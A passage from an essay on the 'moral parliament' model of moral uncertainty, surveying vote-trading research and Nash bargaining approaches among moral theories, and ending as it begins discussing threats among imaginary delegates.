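The deal in the ten-issue example also depends on trust if the parliament votes on the issues one at a time. If issue 1 comes first, the majority may let the minority win it, only for the minority to break its promise and vote its own way on the other nine. The minority then ends up with 100.9 points and the majority with 81, less than the 81.9 it would have had without a deal. If issue 1 comes last, the majority can break its promise instead, which leaves the minority with 10 points and the majority with 90.9. The side that has to deliver first should therefore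 refuse the deal unless something binds the other side.

A participant on LessWrong thought that the easiest solution was for delegates to sell their votes outright, since they cannot take back a vote once they have sold it. Lloyd simply assumes that the contracts hold. Lloyd argues that if the person fails to act on the first half of a deal between theories, this does not change what they should do when it is time to act on the second half.

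Even among delegates who keep their word, the trade fails if the majority's 90 delegates always vote together and know that the option with the most votes wins. They get all 91 points without a deal and 90 with the full swap, so the minority has nothing to offer them, as with the egoists in Bostrom's example.

The minority has votes to trade if the 90 are two parties of 45 that oppose each other on issues 2 to 10. Suppose both still oppose the minority on issue 1 and have the same stakes as before. The minority's ten votes now decide each of the other nine issues. One of the larger parties can concede issue 1, which is worth one point to it, in exchange for the minority's votes on the other nine, which are worth 90 points to it in total. Its 45 votes and the minority's ten are enough to carry issue 1 against the remaining 45. The minority gets the issue it cares about under open majority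 rule, without a real or pretended lottery. The party left out loses all nine issues, so it has good reason to offer the minority issue 1 and a few of the others as well.

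## What economists have found about vote trading

When a small party and a large one trade votes, they can leave other parties worse off. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have argued about whether these losses outweigh the traders' gains. They mostly study small committees that vote by majority rule on several yes-or-no proposals.

Vote trading, or logrolling, has long had a bad name. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) note that one dictionary's political examples of "logrolling", which begin in 1812, are all disapproving. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter "Simple Majority Voting", they complained that theorists of democracy had paid little attention to how voting rules actually work.

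Buchanan and Tullock started from the fact that voters face many decisions and disagree about which matter most, according to Casella and Macé's survey of later research, *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (2020). Majority rule gives the same weight to someone who barely cares about a proposal and someone who cares intensely. Trading lets voters give up influence where they care little and gain it where they care a lot.

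Tullock also made two bolder claims about the Condorcet winner, the outcome that a majority prefers to every other outcome. An outcome here is a complete list of which proposals pass and which fail. There may be no Condorcet winner, because different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tullock claimed that trading would lead voters to the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. If none exists but logrolling is the norm, Tullock wrote, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes".

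In 1967, R. E. Park undercut the first claim by observing that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, can only be the outcome that the committee would reach without trading. If an outcome goes against the majority's wishes on any proposal, a majority would prefer to reverse that result and leave the others alone, so the outcome can't be the Condorcet winner. That leaves only the outcome in which the majority gets its way on every proposal, which is what happens if everyone votes sincerely and nobody trades. The argument requires that a voter's opinion of one proposal not depend on what happens to the others, an assumption common to most later theory.

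Trading can therefore at best return a committee to a Condorcet winner it already had. This counts against Tullock's claim but not against Bostrom's prediction. When 90 egoist delegates face 10 utilitarians, the Condorcet winner is a complete victory for egoism, and any concession to the utilitarians moves the parliament away from it. Casella and Macé say that the Condorcet winner is the wrong standard if the goal is to protect a minority.

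### The paradox of vote trading

Riker and Brams found that under majority rule, a trade can benefit both sides only if it changes the results of at least two proposals, because each trader has to win something they would otherwise have lost. Each trader must therefore give up a pivotal vote. A vote that can't change a result has no value to a recipient who expects no further trades, however much they care about the proposal. Casella and Macé point out that voters on the losing side of every issue have no valuable votes to give away, so logrolling can't help them.

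Riker and Brams's best-known example has three voters and six proposals. Each number is a voter's gain or loss if the proposal passes, and a proposal that fails is worth 0 to everyone.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter gets 2 points in total. But voter 2 strongly opposes Y and only mildly supports X, while voter 3 strongly opposes X and only mildly supports Y. So voter 2 agrees to vote against X in return for voter 3 voting against Y, and both proposals fail. The other two pairs then make similar deals.

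| Trade | Proposals it defeats | Voter 1's total | Voter 2's total | Voter 3's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 | X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 | W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 | T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each trade, each trader gains 2 points and the third voter loses 6. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality. The traders have no reason to consider it, because neither of them bears it. After all three trades, each voter has gained 2 points twice and lost 6 once, so all three are worse off than if nobody had traded.

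Refusing to trade would not have protected voter 1. After their first deal, voters 2 and 3 can make another that defeats W and V. This leaves voters 2 and 3 with 5 points each and voter 1 with −8. Casella and Macé use this sequence as an example of trading that stops, since no further deal would benefit everyone involved. The result is also efficient in the economists' sense, because no other outcome is better for all three voters.

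Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but systematic trading can make everybody worse off. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found the same paradox in committees that must decide unanimously, so it isn't limited to majority rule.

Whoever sets the agenda can cause a similar loss even if nobody trades votes. Casella and Macé describe an example based on work by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia. Each of three proposals is worth 3 points to a different voter and −2 to the other two, so each would fail by two votes to one. If all three were combined in a single bill, every voter would lose a point and vote against it. But the agenda setter can cut each proposal in half and pair the halves in three bills. The first bill combines half of voter 1's proposal with half of voter 2's. Each of these voters gains 1.5 points from their own proposal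 and loses 1 from the other's, so they pass the bill against voter 3. The other two bills pass in the same way. The committee has then approved all three proposals in full, and each voter has lost a point. A careless choice of motions could cause the same kind of loss in a moral parliament.

### Where the trading stops

A trade that changes the results may give other voters a reason to trade, so it isn't obvious that trading ever ends. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, settled this question for voters who exchange votes like physical ballots, so that nobody can break a promise. The voters in their model are short-sighted and judge each trade as if the committee would vote immediately afterwards.

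In Riker and Brams's example, each trader gives away a vote on a proposal with 2 points at stake and receives a vote on a proposal with 4 at stake. The supply of votes on important proposals is limited, so voters can't keep making such trades forever. Casella and Palfrey proved that trading always stops if voters trade in pairs and exchange only votes that affect the results. If larger groups can trade, or if trades include votes that don't affect the results, trading can cycle forever. Even then, some sequence of trades always leads to a stopping point, and voters will eventually reach one if every beneficial trade has some chance of happening.

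Whether that stopping point is good depends on who can trade. If the whole committee can make a deal together, trading can't stop at an outcome that is worse for everyone than some alternative. If only pairs can trade, it can, as when Riker and Brams's three voters all end with 0. And with more than three voters and more than two proposals, trading may stop somewhere other than the Condorcet winner, even if one exists. Casella and Palfrey prove this with the following example.

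| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Proposal B | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| Proposal C | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The example also shows that trading can leave a voter with one overriding concern worse off. Without trading, all three proposals pass and voter 2, who cares most about stopping A, has a total of −2. So voter 2 gives voter 3 a vote on B in return for one on A. A and B now fail, C still passes, and voter 2's total rises to 4. But voters 4 and 5 then trade votes on A and B, and both pass again. Finally, voters 1 and 3 trade votes on B and C and defeat both. Trading stops there with only A passing, so voter 2 has failed to stop A, has also lost C, and ends with −7.

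Nobody cheated voter 2, who still holds the extra vote on A, but that vote stopped being enough when voter 5 bought one too. The two-party deal in the ten-issue example avoided this risk because no third party could outbid the minority. In a parliament with several theories, a minority that wins its favourite issue through a trade could lose it again before the vote, even if every delegate is honest.

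Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested the theory in a laboratory with committees of five people who voted on two or three proposals. The experimenters assigned each participant a side on every proposal and awarded points when that side won. Participants could see how many points everyone else had at stake and could offer one vote in exchange for another until the trading period ended. The computer then cast their votes.

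About two thirds or more of the committees stopped trading at a point where no further trade between two members would have benefited both. On average, participants gained and lost votes on the proposals where the theory predicted they would. Although 96 per cent of the committees made at least one trade, the final result was often the same as if they had made none. Only 17 to 26 per cent of trades, depending on the set of proposals, immediately benefited both traders. Participants often collected votes on proposals that mattered to them even when the extra votes changed nothing, perhaps to protect against later trades by others. This made majorities larger and harder to overturn.

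In committees with three proposals, a trade was more than twice as likely to leave both traders worse off by the final vote as to leave both better off, so if the participants were trying to look ahead, they did it poorly.

### Moving one's own votes between issues

Voters can also shift their influence towards the issues they care about without trading with anyone. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) describes a system in which each committee member gets a fixed number of votes to divide as they like over a series of yes-or-no decisions. A minority can win an issue by casting more votes on it than the majority does, but typically only where its members care a lot and the majority cares little. Unlike logrolling, the system can help a minority that would lose every issue under ordinary majority rule.

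In the ten-issue example, the minority's 10 delegates would have 100 votes and could put them all on issue 1. The majority would have 900. If it spread them evenly, it would cast 90 votes on each issue and lose issue 1. But if it knew what the minority cared about, it could put 101 votes on issue 1 and still have 799 for the other nine issues, where the minority would have none left. The majority can't guarantee a win on every issue, because 101 votes on each would take 1,010. So the minority can win only if the majority doesn't know where the minority will spend its votes.

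Quadratic voting makes each additional vote on an issue more expensive than the one before. In the original version, voters buy votes with money. In the version for several issues, each voter has a budget of credits called voices, and casting $v$ votes on an issue costs $v^2$ voices. Suppose that a voter has one voice, which they can divide as finely as they like, and believes that every vote adds the same amount to the chance of winning. If $x_k$ is how much the voter has at stake in issue $k$, the best number of votes to cast on it is

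$$v_k = \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Each voter's votes are proportional to their stakes, but the denominator gives every voter the same overall influence, whatever scale they use. This is close to the proposal to rescale moral theories to the same variance before averaging them. Nobody has to judge whether one theory's points are worth more than another's, although the result depends on which issues are on the agenda.

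With the ten-issue figures, the minority's delegates would cast about 10 votes in total on issue 1 and the majority's about 3. The majority would win each of the other issues by about 30 votes to 0.1. Quadratic voting would thus give the result that Bostrom predicted from bargaining, but it would favor the minority less than a trade would. The majority would win issue 1 if it had more than about 3.4 points at stake there, whereas it would agree to the full swap if it had less than 10 at stake.

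The result also depends on the majority's delegates voting in proportion to their stakes. If they divided their voices equally among the ten issues, they would cast about 28 votes on each. The minority can cast at most 10 votes on any issue, so it would lose every issue. Storable votes protect a small party better in this respect, because a majority that splits its votes evenly can be defeated on one issue.

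To see how the two systems might work with real preferences, Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez surveyed about 600 Californians on four propositions intended for the state's 2016 ballot. Some respondents had one extra vote to cast on a proposition of their choice. Others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes of ordinary weight or fewer votes of greater weight, down to a single vote that counted double. Respondents divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to them. The researchers then resampled the answers to simulate 10,000 elections under each system.

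The minority won at least one of the four propositions in 30 to 40 per cent of the simulations. On average, this did not reduce total welfare, measured by the importance points. Both systems achieved 80 to 99 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 72 to 95 per cent under ordinary majority voting. Quadratic voting produced more minority victories than the other system and usually a larger share of the gain. But where majority voting already did well, quadratic voting often let a minority win when the majority had more at stake.

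Casella and Macé conclude from their survey that neither trading votes for other votes nor selling them for money reliably improves on majority rule, because the gains depend on strong and usually special assumptions. They find more encouraging results for systems in which voters can only shift their own votes from one decision to another. But they doubt that economists alone can say whether the improvement justifies giving up majority rule, which voters understand and regard as legitimate.

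### From voters to moral theories

The welfare figures from California don't carry over to a moral parliament. They come from adding up importance points, which assumes that one person's hundred points matter as much as another's. Making the same assumption about moral theories would be an intertheoretic comparison. Riker and Brams's paradox doesn't depend on such comparisons, because each voter ends up worse off by their own standards. Casella and Palfrey's theorems don't either, because they use only each voter's ranking of the possible outcomes.

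The theorems assume short-sighted voters, but we can also imagine delegates who foresee every later trade. Casella and Macé report that such foresight can make matters worse. If voters judge each trade by where the whole sequence will end, in some cases no sequence leads to a stable result. They add that this depends on how one defines foresight, so it would be rash to assume that delegates with foresight would trade either better or worse.

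For delegates who believe in Bostrom's lottery, every vote is worth something, not only the pivotal ones. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) gives an example in which people sell votes for money. Ann and Alex favour one option, worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex, while Bob favours another, worth 30 to him. Under majority rule, Bob needs one more vote. Above a price of 12, Ann and Alex both want to sell, and below 10 neither does. In between, Alex sells, but Ann's vote can then no longer affect the result, so Ann would sell it for any price. No price makes the number of votes for sale equal the number Bob wants. Under the lottery, each vote is worth a third of its holder's stake, or 4 to Ann, 3.33 to Alex and 10 to Bob, so Bob can buy both votes at any price between 4 and 10.

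Dimitrios Xefteris and Nicholas Ziros studied vote markets under a similar rule, in which each side's share of power equals its share of the votes. If voters don't know one another's preferences and are equally likely to be on either side, they can all expect to do at least as well with trading as without it. If they know one another's preferences, trading can reduce total welfare. A laboratory test by Nikolas Tsakas and colleagues broadly supported the first prediction, though some voters were worse off in the long run. Delegates who know how much each issue matters to everyone else, as in the ten-issue example, are closer to the case in which trading can reduce total welfare.

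The lottery doesn't remove the harm to third parties either. Suppose Riker and Brams's three voters are moral theories with a third of the delegates each. If nobody trades, each proposal has a two-thirds chance of passing, and each theory expects 1.33 points. After the same three deals, each proposal has a one-third chance and each theory expects 0.67. Trading between pairs would stop there under majority rule, but it continues under the lottery because each theory can still exchange its votes on two proposals worth 3 points to it for votes on proposals where it has 4 points at stake. Three more deals make all six proposals certain to fail, which leaves every theory with nothing, even though each of the six deals was good for both theories that made it. To keep their 1.33 points, the three theories would have to negotiate a single agreement together instead of trading in pairs.

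## Bargaining models of the parliament

Bargaining theory studies what parties would agree on if they negotiated a single deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed an answer in 1950, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply it to moral uncertainty. In their model there are no votes. Each theory is a bargainer weighted by the person's credence in it, and a formula selects the agreement. For three theories with equal credence and the scores of Riker and Brams's voters, the formula selects a deal that passes all six proposals. Each theory gets 2 points, compared with 1.33 from the lottery that applies if there is no deal.

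### The Nash solution

The weighted Nash bargaining solution is the option $a$ that maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u_i(a)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of theories, $p_i$ is the person's credence in theory $i$, and $u_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on that theory. The disagreement point is the outcome if bargaining fails, and $d_i$ is its score on theory $i$, so the bracket is the gain from agreement on that theory. An option is eligible only if it scores at least $d_i$ on every theory $i$. The options include lotteries, and a lottery's score on each theory is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its possible results.

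The formula needs no intertheoretic comparison. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies the product for every option by $1{,}000^{p_i}$, so the same option still comes first. Adding a constant to the scores makes no difference, because it raises $u_i$ and $d_i$ equally.

The way one counts theories also does not matter. Splitting a theory with 90 per cent credence into ten identical copies with 9 per cent each leaves the Nash product unchanged, since $x^{0.09}$ multiplied by itself ten times is $x^{0.9}$. Near-copies also cause little trouble. Under the hidden plurality rule, 80 delegates who split their votes among five similar options lost to a party of 20. In the Nash model, if every theory takes the worst available result as its disagreement point, the rival option gets a 20 per cent chance and the five similar options share the remaining 80 per cent.

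Among people, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Among theories in one person's head, there isn't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds of disagreement point:

- the worst available score on each theory, which they call "anti-utopia";
- a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory;
- something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing or doing what is best on non-moral grounds.

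They don't settle on a disagreement point. They see the task as finding one that makes the whole theory give satisfactory verdicts.

A careless choice can produce odd results. In one example, Abdullah has to choose among four grant applications and is unsure whether animals count morally.

| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
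| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are no better than any other option on either theory and worse than all of them on one, but including them can change what Abdullah should do. Suppose he is evenly split between the theories and the disagreement point is the worst score in each column. Without the rat experiments, that point is (10, 0), and Abdullah should fund disease eradication. With them, it falls to (−50, 0), and cash transfers win, because disagreement is now much worse on the first theory, which weakens its bargaining position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring options like the rat experiments when fixing the worst scores.

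### Jenny's two choices

Jenny's case is the best example in the model's favor. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give away $1 million. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give her four combined options the scores below, and the worst score on either theory is −10. The last column is the product of the square roots of the two theories' gains over −10.

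| Option | Utilitarianism | Common sense | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 | 1 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The second option wins easily, and no lottery does better. Each theory gets its way on the issue where it has 19 points at stake and gives up the one where it has only one. This is the exchange Bostrom predicted, but between theories of equal size.

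To see what a smaller theory would get, let Jenny's credence in common sense be $p$, and let $q$ be the probability that she lets the two die and funds the extinction-risk work. Otherwise she follows utilitarianism on both issues. The utilitarian gain over the disagreement point is $20-q$ and the common-sense gain is $19q$, so the bargain maximises

$$(20-q)^{1-p}\,(19q)^{p}$$

The maximum is at $q=20p$, capped at 1. Common sense therefore wins its important issue with certainty if Jenny has at least 5 per cent credence in it. Below that, it wins with probability $20p$, which is 20 per cent if her credence is 1 per cent.

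The multiplier of 20 depends only on the utilitarian side, which has 20 points at stake and loses one if Jenny spares the one person. If utilitarianism lost four of its 20 points instead, the multiplier would be 5, and common sense would need 20 per cent credence to be sure of winning. In the earlier vote-trading arithmetic, the same multiplier gave the largest number of votes a majority would sell. The Nash solution thus gives a theory with very little credence the best deal possible. When common sense has 1 per cent credence, the utilitarian side expects 19.8 points above the worst case, exactly as it would under the credence-weighted lottery, and common sense gets the whole benefit of the bargain.

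But that generosity depends on the disagreement point. If failed talks lead to the lottery instead of the worst case, credence counts against the small theory twice, in its exponent and in what it can expect if talks fail. Kaczmarek and colleagues have a third version, which uses the lottery as the disagreement point for choices like Jenny's but drops the exponents, so credence counts only once.

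| Version | Chance of winning its main issue at 1 per cent credence | Credence needed to be certain of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, worst case if talks fail | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Unweighted formula, lottery if talks fail | 10.5 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| Weighted formula, lottery if talks fail | 1.2 per cent | 20.4 per cent |

All three versions support Bostrom's prediction for a theory with about a fifth of the credence. For a theory with 1 per cent, the results range from a substantial chance of winning to almost no improvement on the lottery. If Jenny does whatever the bargain makes most likely, the theory with 1 per cent loses under all three.

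### One bargain or several

Jenny gets the good compromise only if she bargains over both issues at once. If she takes them separately, a credence-weighted lottery settles each one. At equal credence, the lotteries are two coin tosses and each theory's expected score is 0, although a combination that scores 9 for both was available. At 1 per cent credence in common sense, separating the issues cuts that theory's chance of winning the issue that matters to it from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

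Bargaining models face what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. In principle, the right bargain covers every choice a person will ever face, but nobody can work out a bargain that large. A usable theory must therefore give roughly the same advice when applied to a manageable set of those choices as when applied to all of them, and bargaining theory doesn't. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also think any way of selecting the set would be arbitrary.

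Newberry and Ord find the same dilemma in their parliament and attribute it to the fact that credence alone determines how many delegates each theory gets for each decision. If the delegates consider narrow decisions one at a time, nothing prompts them to concede an early decision that hardly matters to their theory in exchange for a later one that does.

Their common-sense answer is to convene the parliament for decisions with non-trivial moral stakes and fairly well-defined options. But each of Jenny's choices meets that description on its own, so under this rule the two could still be decided separately, which is what causes the problem.

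Kaczmarek and colleagues defend their rule that the bargain should cover whatever the person can decide on now, because a theory of moral uncertainty is for people who are trying to decide what to do. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it doesn't guarantee good sequences of choices. If Jenny hears about the $1 million only after she has made the first choice, she has to bargain twice, and the wasteful combinations are possible again.

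MEC avoids the problem if the theories share a scale, because the scores for separate issues add up. It has less of an advantage if someone first has to construct the scale. Suppose Jenny rescales each theory so that the gap between its best and worst available option is 1. If she does this for each choice separately, both theories have one point at stake each time, so every choice is a tie and she may again choose any of the four combinations. If she rescales once for both choices together, the compromise wins. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that My Favourite Theory's problem with sequences of choices also affects other approaches that avoid intertheoretic comparisons, including this kind of rescaling. Rescaling over all possible options, instead of those at hand, brings back the problem of how to weight them. The difficulty seems to come from avoiding intertheoretic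 comparisons rather than from bargaining in particular.

### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin for it

Many people divide their donations when they are unsure where to give. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who has a fixed budget and can fund work against poverty or work for animals. On one theory, animal suffering counts for little and the poverty work is enormously better. On another, the animal work is enormously better. If each extra pound does as much good as the last, MEC recommends giving everything to one cause unless the two tie exactly, while the Nash solution with the worst-case disagreement point recommends dividing the money in proportion to James's credences in the two theories.

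Lotteries cast doubt on this apparent success for bargaining. If James is 60 per cent confident in the first theory, a 60–40 split achieves 60 per cent of the value possible according to that theory. So does, in expectation, a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to poverty and a 40 per cent chance of giving everything to animals. The second theory also ranks the two options equally, so the bargaining model does too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who favour splitting would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole budget. They conclude that MEC handles such cases better, because either the value of extra money diminishes, in which case MEC can also recommend a split, or splitting isn't an improvement.

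One could reply that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, the causes would get about the same shares as if every donor had split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this reply confuses two problems, since it uses a theory of moral uncertainty to coordinate many donors. Lloyd is less sure that the indifference is implausible.

The cause of the indifference is easier to see if one takes the logarithm of the Nash product, which gives

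$$\sum_i p_i \log\bigl(u_i(a)-d_i\bigr)$$

This is the formula for MEC with each score replaced by the logarithm of a gain. Each further point of gain counts for less than the one before, so the model favours options that give every theory a reasonable amount. But the model applies the logarithm after averaging each theory's score across the possible facts. It therefore penalises risk that comes from uncertainty about which theory is true, but not risk that comes from uncertainty about the facts. An act that is a gamble between triumph and catastrophe according to every theory can do as well as one that is safe according to every theory, provided each theory gives both acts the same average score.

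Lotteries also weaken the case for compromise that Newberry and Ord made against MEC. In the earlier example, option A scored 10 and 0 on two theories, B scored 0 and 10, and C scored 4 on both. The Nash model, like MEC, never chooses C, because a coin toss between A and B gives an expected score of 5 on each theory. If C scores 6 on both, the Nash model with the worst-case disagreement point chooses C with certainty when credence in the first theory is between 40 and 60 per cent, as MEC does. Outside that range, the Nash model still gives C some chance, but MEC does not. At 80 per cent credence in the first theory, the Nash model gives A and C a probability of one half each, whereas MEC chooses A.

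Excluding lotteries would let the poorer compromise, C, win, but it would also give too much power to theories with little credence. A and B each leave one theory with no gain over its worst case, so their Nash products are zero. C would win even if the person were 99 per cent confident in the first theory, because a theory with 1 per cent credence could veto whatever it ranked last.

### How far the model resists fanaticism

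In the Nash model, a theory can't gain influence by assigning larger stakes to every option, because rescaling all its scores doesn't change the outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost certain that the best charity saves children from malaria. Another charity, the "Against Hell Foundation", reliably converts people to a religion and, if the religion is true, saves their souls from eternal damnation. Under MEC, a tiny credence in the religion could redirect the whole donation. In a bargain, the religious view has only a tiny weight or share, however much value it assigns to a soul.

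Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this protection is incomplete. Take a choice between two options, where theory 1 favours $a_1$ and theory 2 favours $a_2$. The Nash solution is $a_2$, with certainty, if

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{u_1(a_1)-u_1(a_2)}{u_1(a_2)-d_1}\times\frac{u_2(a_2)-d_2}{u_2(a_2)-u_2(a_1)}$$

The first fraction compares what theory 1 would lose by conceding with what it would still gain over disagreement. Suppose that theory 1 would lose 1 point by conceding but would still be 200 points better off than if the talks failed. Theory 2 prefers $a_2$ to $a_1$ by 100 points, and $a_1$ is 1 point better for it than disagreement. The right-hand side is then about 0.005. If theory 2 has 1 per cent credence, the ratio on the left is about 0.01, so theory 2 gets its way outright, even in a single decision with nothing to trade. It has this power because theory 1 has far more to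 lose if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether the condition holds in the real cases that worry people, since that depends on where the disagreement point lies.

Their own example of fanaticism raises a further difficulty. Heiyau is nearly sure that insects are not sentient, but about $10^{19}$ of them are alive at any time, so she devotes almost all her time and money to relieving their suffering. Whether insects are sentient is arguably a question of fact. If so, a single moral theory on which all suffering counts could already imply that Heiyau should help the insects, because in the model each theory handles factual uncertainty by averaging over the possibilities. Bargaining would not prevent this, because it restrains theories in which she has little credence, and here the improbable claim is a factual one within a theory she believes.

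In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, mainly because of small worlds and its treatment of budgets. They thought the most plausible resistance to this verdict would come from people who find fanaticism intolerable, though they weren't certain that fanaticism is a fault. In the version they published in 2024, they were more favourable to bargaining, concluding that it was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC.

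### Shares instead of weights

Kaczmarek and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion by changing what the theories bargain with. Their model is a market in which each theory owns a share of the person's resources, as in Lloyd's approach. The share equals the person's credence in the theory, and the theory may spend it freely. Theories trade only if both sides gain, and the disagreement point is the outcome if each spends its own share. Michael Plant, one of the three, had made a less formal case for "internal bargaining" in 2022.

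They begin with the example of Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but can't decide between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. They point to the billions of dollars that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away, apparently on similar lines. This example supports the intuition less than it seems to, because the "worldviews" among which those funds are divided also differ about matters of fact, and the three philosophers themselves call the published rationale somewhat imprecise.

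Kaczmarek and colleagues also question the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty that supports MEC. A gambler can measure every possible outcome in dollars won or lost, but moral theories may not share a common scale. They think it is more natural to look for the best compromise among theories than for the best gamble on which is true. They offer these points as reasons to consider an alternative to MEC, not as a refutation of it.

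Literally splitting everything in proportion would be disastrous. In one example, ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft of a flooding mine and twenty canaries in another. You are evenly split between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
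| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts would kill all the animals. Because the choice is among separate actions, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of half the bricks. If there is no deal, the lottery decides, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8 respectively, so the two sides agree to block neither.

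Trade can improve on a proportional split of money as well. Suppose another donor is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong and favours funding contraception. If each side spends its half, the effects cancel out. Both sides see some value in bed nets against malaria. Let $f$, $c$ and $m$ be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, and let the scores be

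$$u_1 = 10f-10c+3m, \qquad u_2 = -10f+10c+3m$$

The proportional split scores 0 on both theories. Giving everything to malaria scores 3 on both and is the Nash solution. If the donor's credence is divided unevenly, with 70 per cent in utilitarianism, the same unweighted formula gives about 66 per cent of the money to malaria, 34 per cent to fertility and nothing to contraception. Both sides still do better than if they had spent their shares separately.

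The shares also address Lloyd's complaint that the original model yields proportional splits only when scores rise linearly with money. Lloyd considers a donor with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. The first theory is averse to risk, so its score rises with the square root of the money spent on health. If failed talks lead to a lottery, global health gets only half the money, because its representative gives up part of its share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. With the worst-case disagreement point, it gets about 43 per cent. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost it money here. If each theory owns its share from the start, failed talks don't lead to a lottery, and the split stays at 60–40.

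Lloyd, Kaczmarek and colleagues also prefer to derive the disagreement point from the idea of ownership rather than adjust it until the verdicts look right. This makes their model more definite than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's, but the model assumes proportional giving. The mathematics provides no independent argument that credence should entitle a theory to a share of the money.

Even with this change, the model still has the original Nash model's requirement that every theory score lotteries by their average result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that this is awkward, since some moral theories don't treat risk that way, and add that MEC has the same problem. Kira's absolute ban on eating pork fits the model if a one-in-ten chance of eating it is a tenth as bad as eating it, but if any chance is as bad as a certainty, no suitable scores exist. The 20 delegates for No Pork could still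 vote against the pie in Newberry and Ord's parliament, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula cannot include them. Lloyd replaces the Nash solution with a different bargaining rule partly for this reason.

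## How delegates might behave: threats, bluffing and neglect of evidence

A bargaining formula computes an agreement directly from the theories' scores, but in the parliament that Bostrom, Newberry and Ord describe, the delegates negotiate for themselves. Skilled negotiators make threats, lie about what they want and avoid inquiries that could weaken their position. Bostrom saw part of this problem early, writing in a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* that the imaginary parliamentarians "should not engage in blackmail etc." but that he and Ord had no full specification of this.

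### Threats

In the ten-issue example, the minority's 10 delegates have 100 points at stake in issue 1 and one point in each of the other issues. The majority's 90 delegates have one point at stake in issue 1 and ten in each of the others. Delegates may add options to a motion, so the minority adds one to issue 2 that scores −1,000 for the majority and 0 for the minority, the same score the minority gets if it loses the issue. It then threatens to cast its ten votes for this option.

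If the majority believes that a lottery will decide the outcome, it sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 100 points. All ten issues together are worth only 91 points to the majority, so it would rather concede them all than let the minority carry out the threat. The minority would lose a tenth of a point by carrying it out.

This threat works only because the majority is wrong about the voting rule, since ten votes can't win under plurality. A participant in the LessWrong discussion, responding to a worry raised by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, noted that the other delegates would be desperate to buy the votes of anyone who threatened to vote against something important. They would feel safe only if the rule had some nonlinearity, such as a threshold, that made a lone holdout harmless. But the lottery is meant to remove the threshold so that a small party has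 something to sell, and this also lets the party blackmail the others.

A majority can make threats under either rule. Suppose issue 1 is about how to treat animals, which the majority hardly cares about. The majority could add a cruel option that scores −1,000 for the minority and 0 for the majority, then threaten to vote for it unless the minority gives up all ten issues.

| Outcome | Minority's points | Majority's points |
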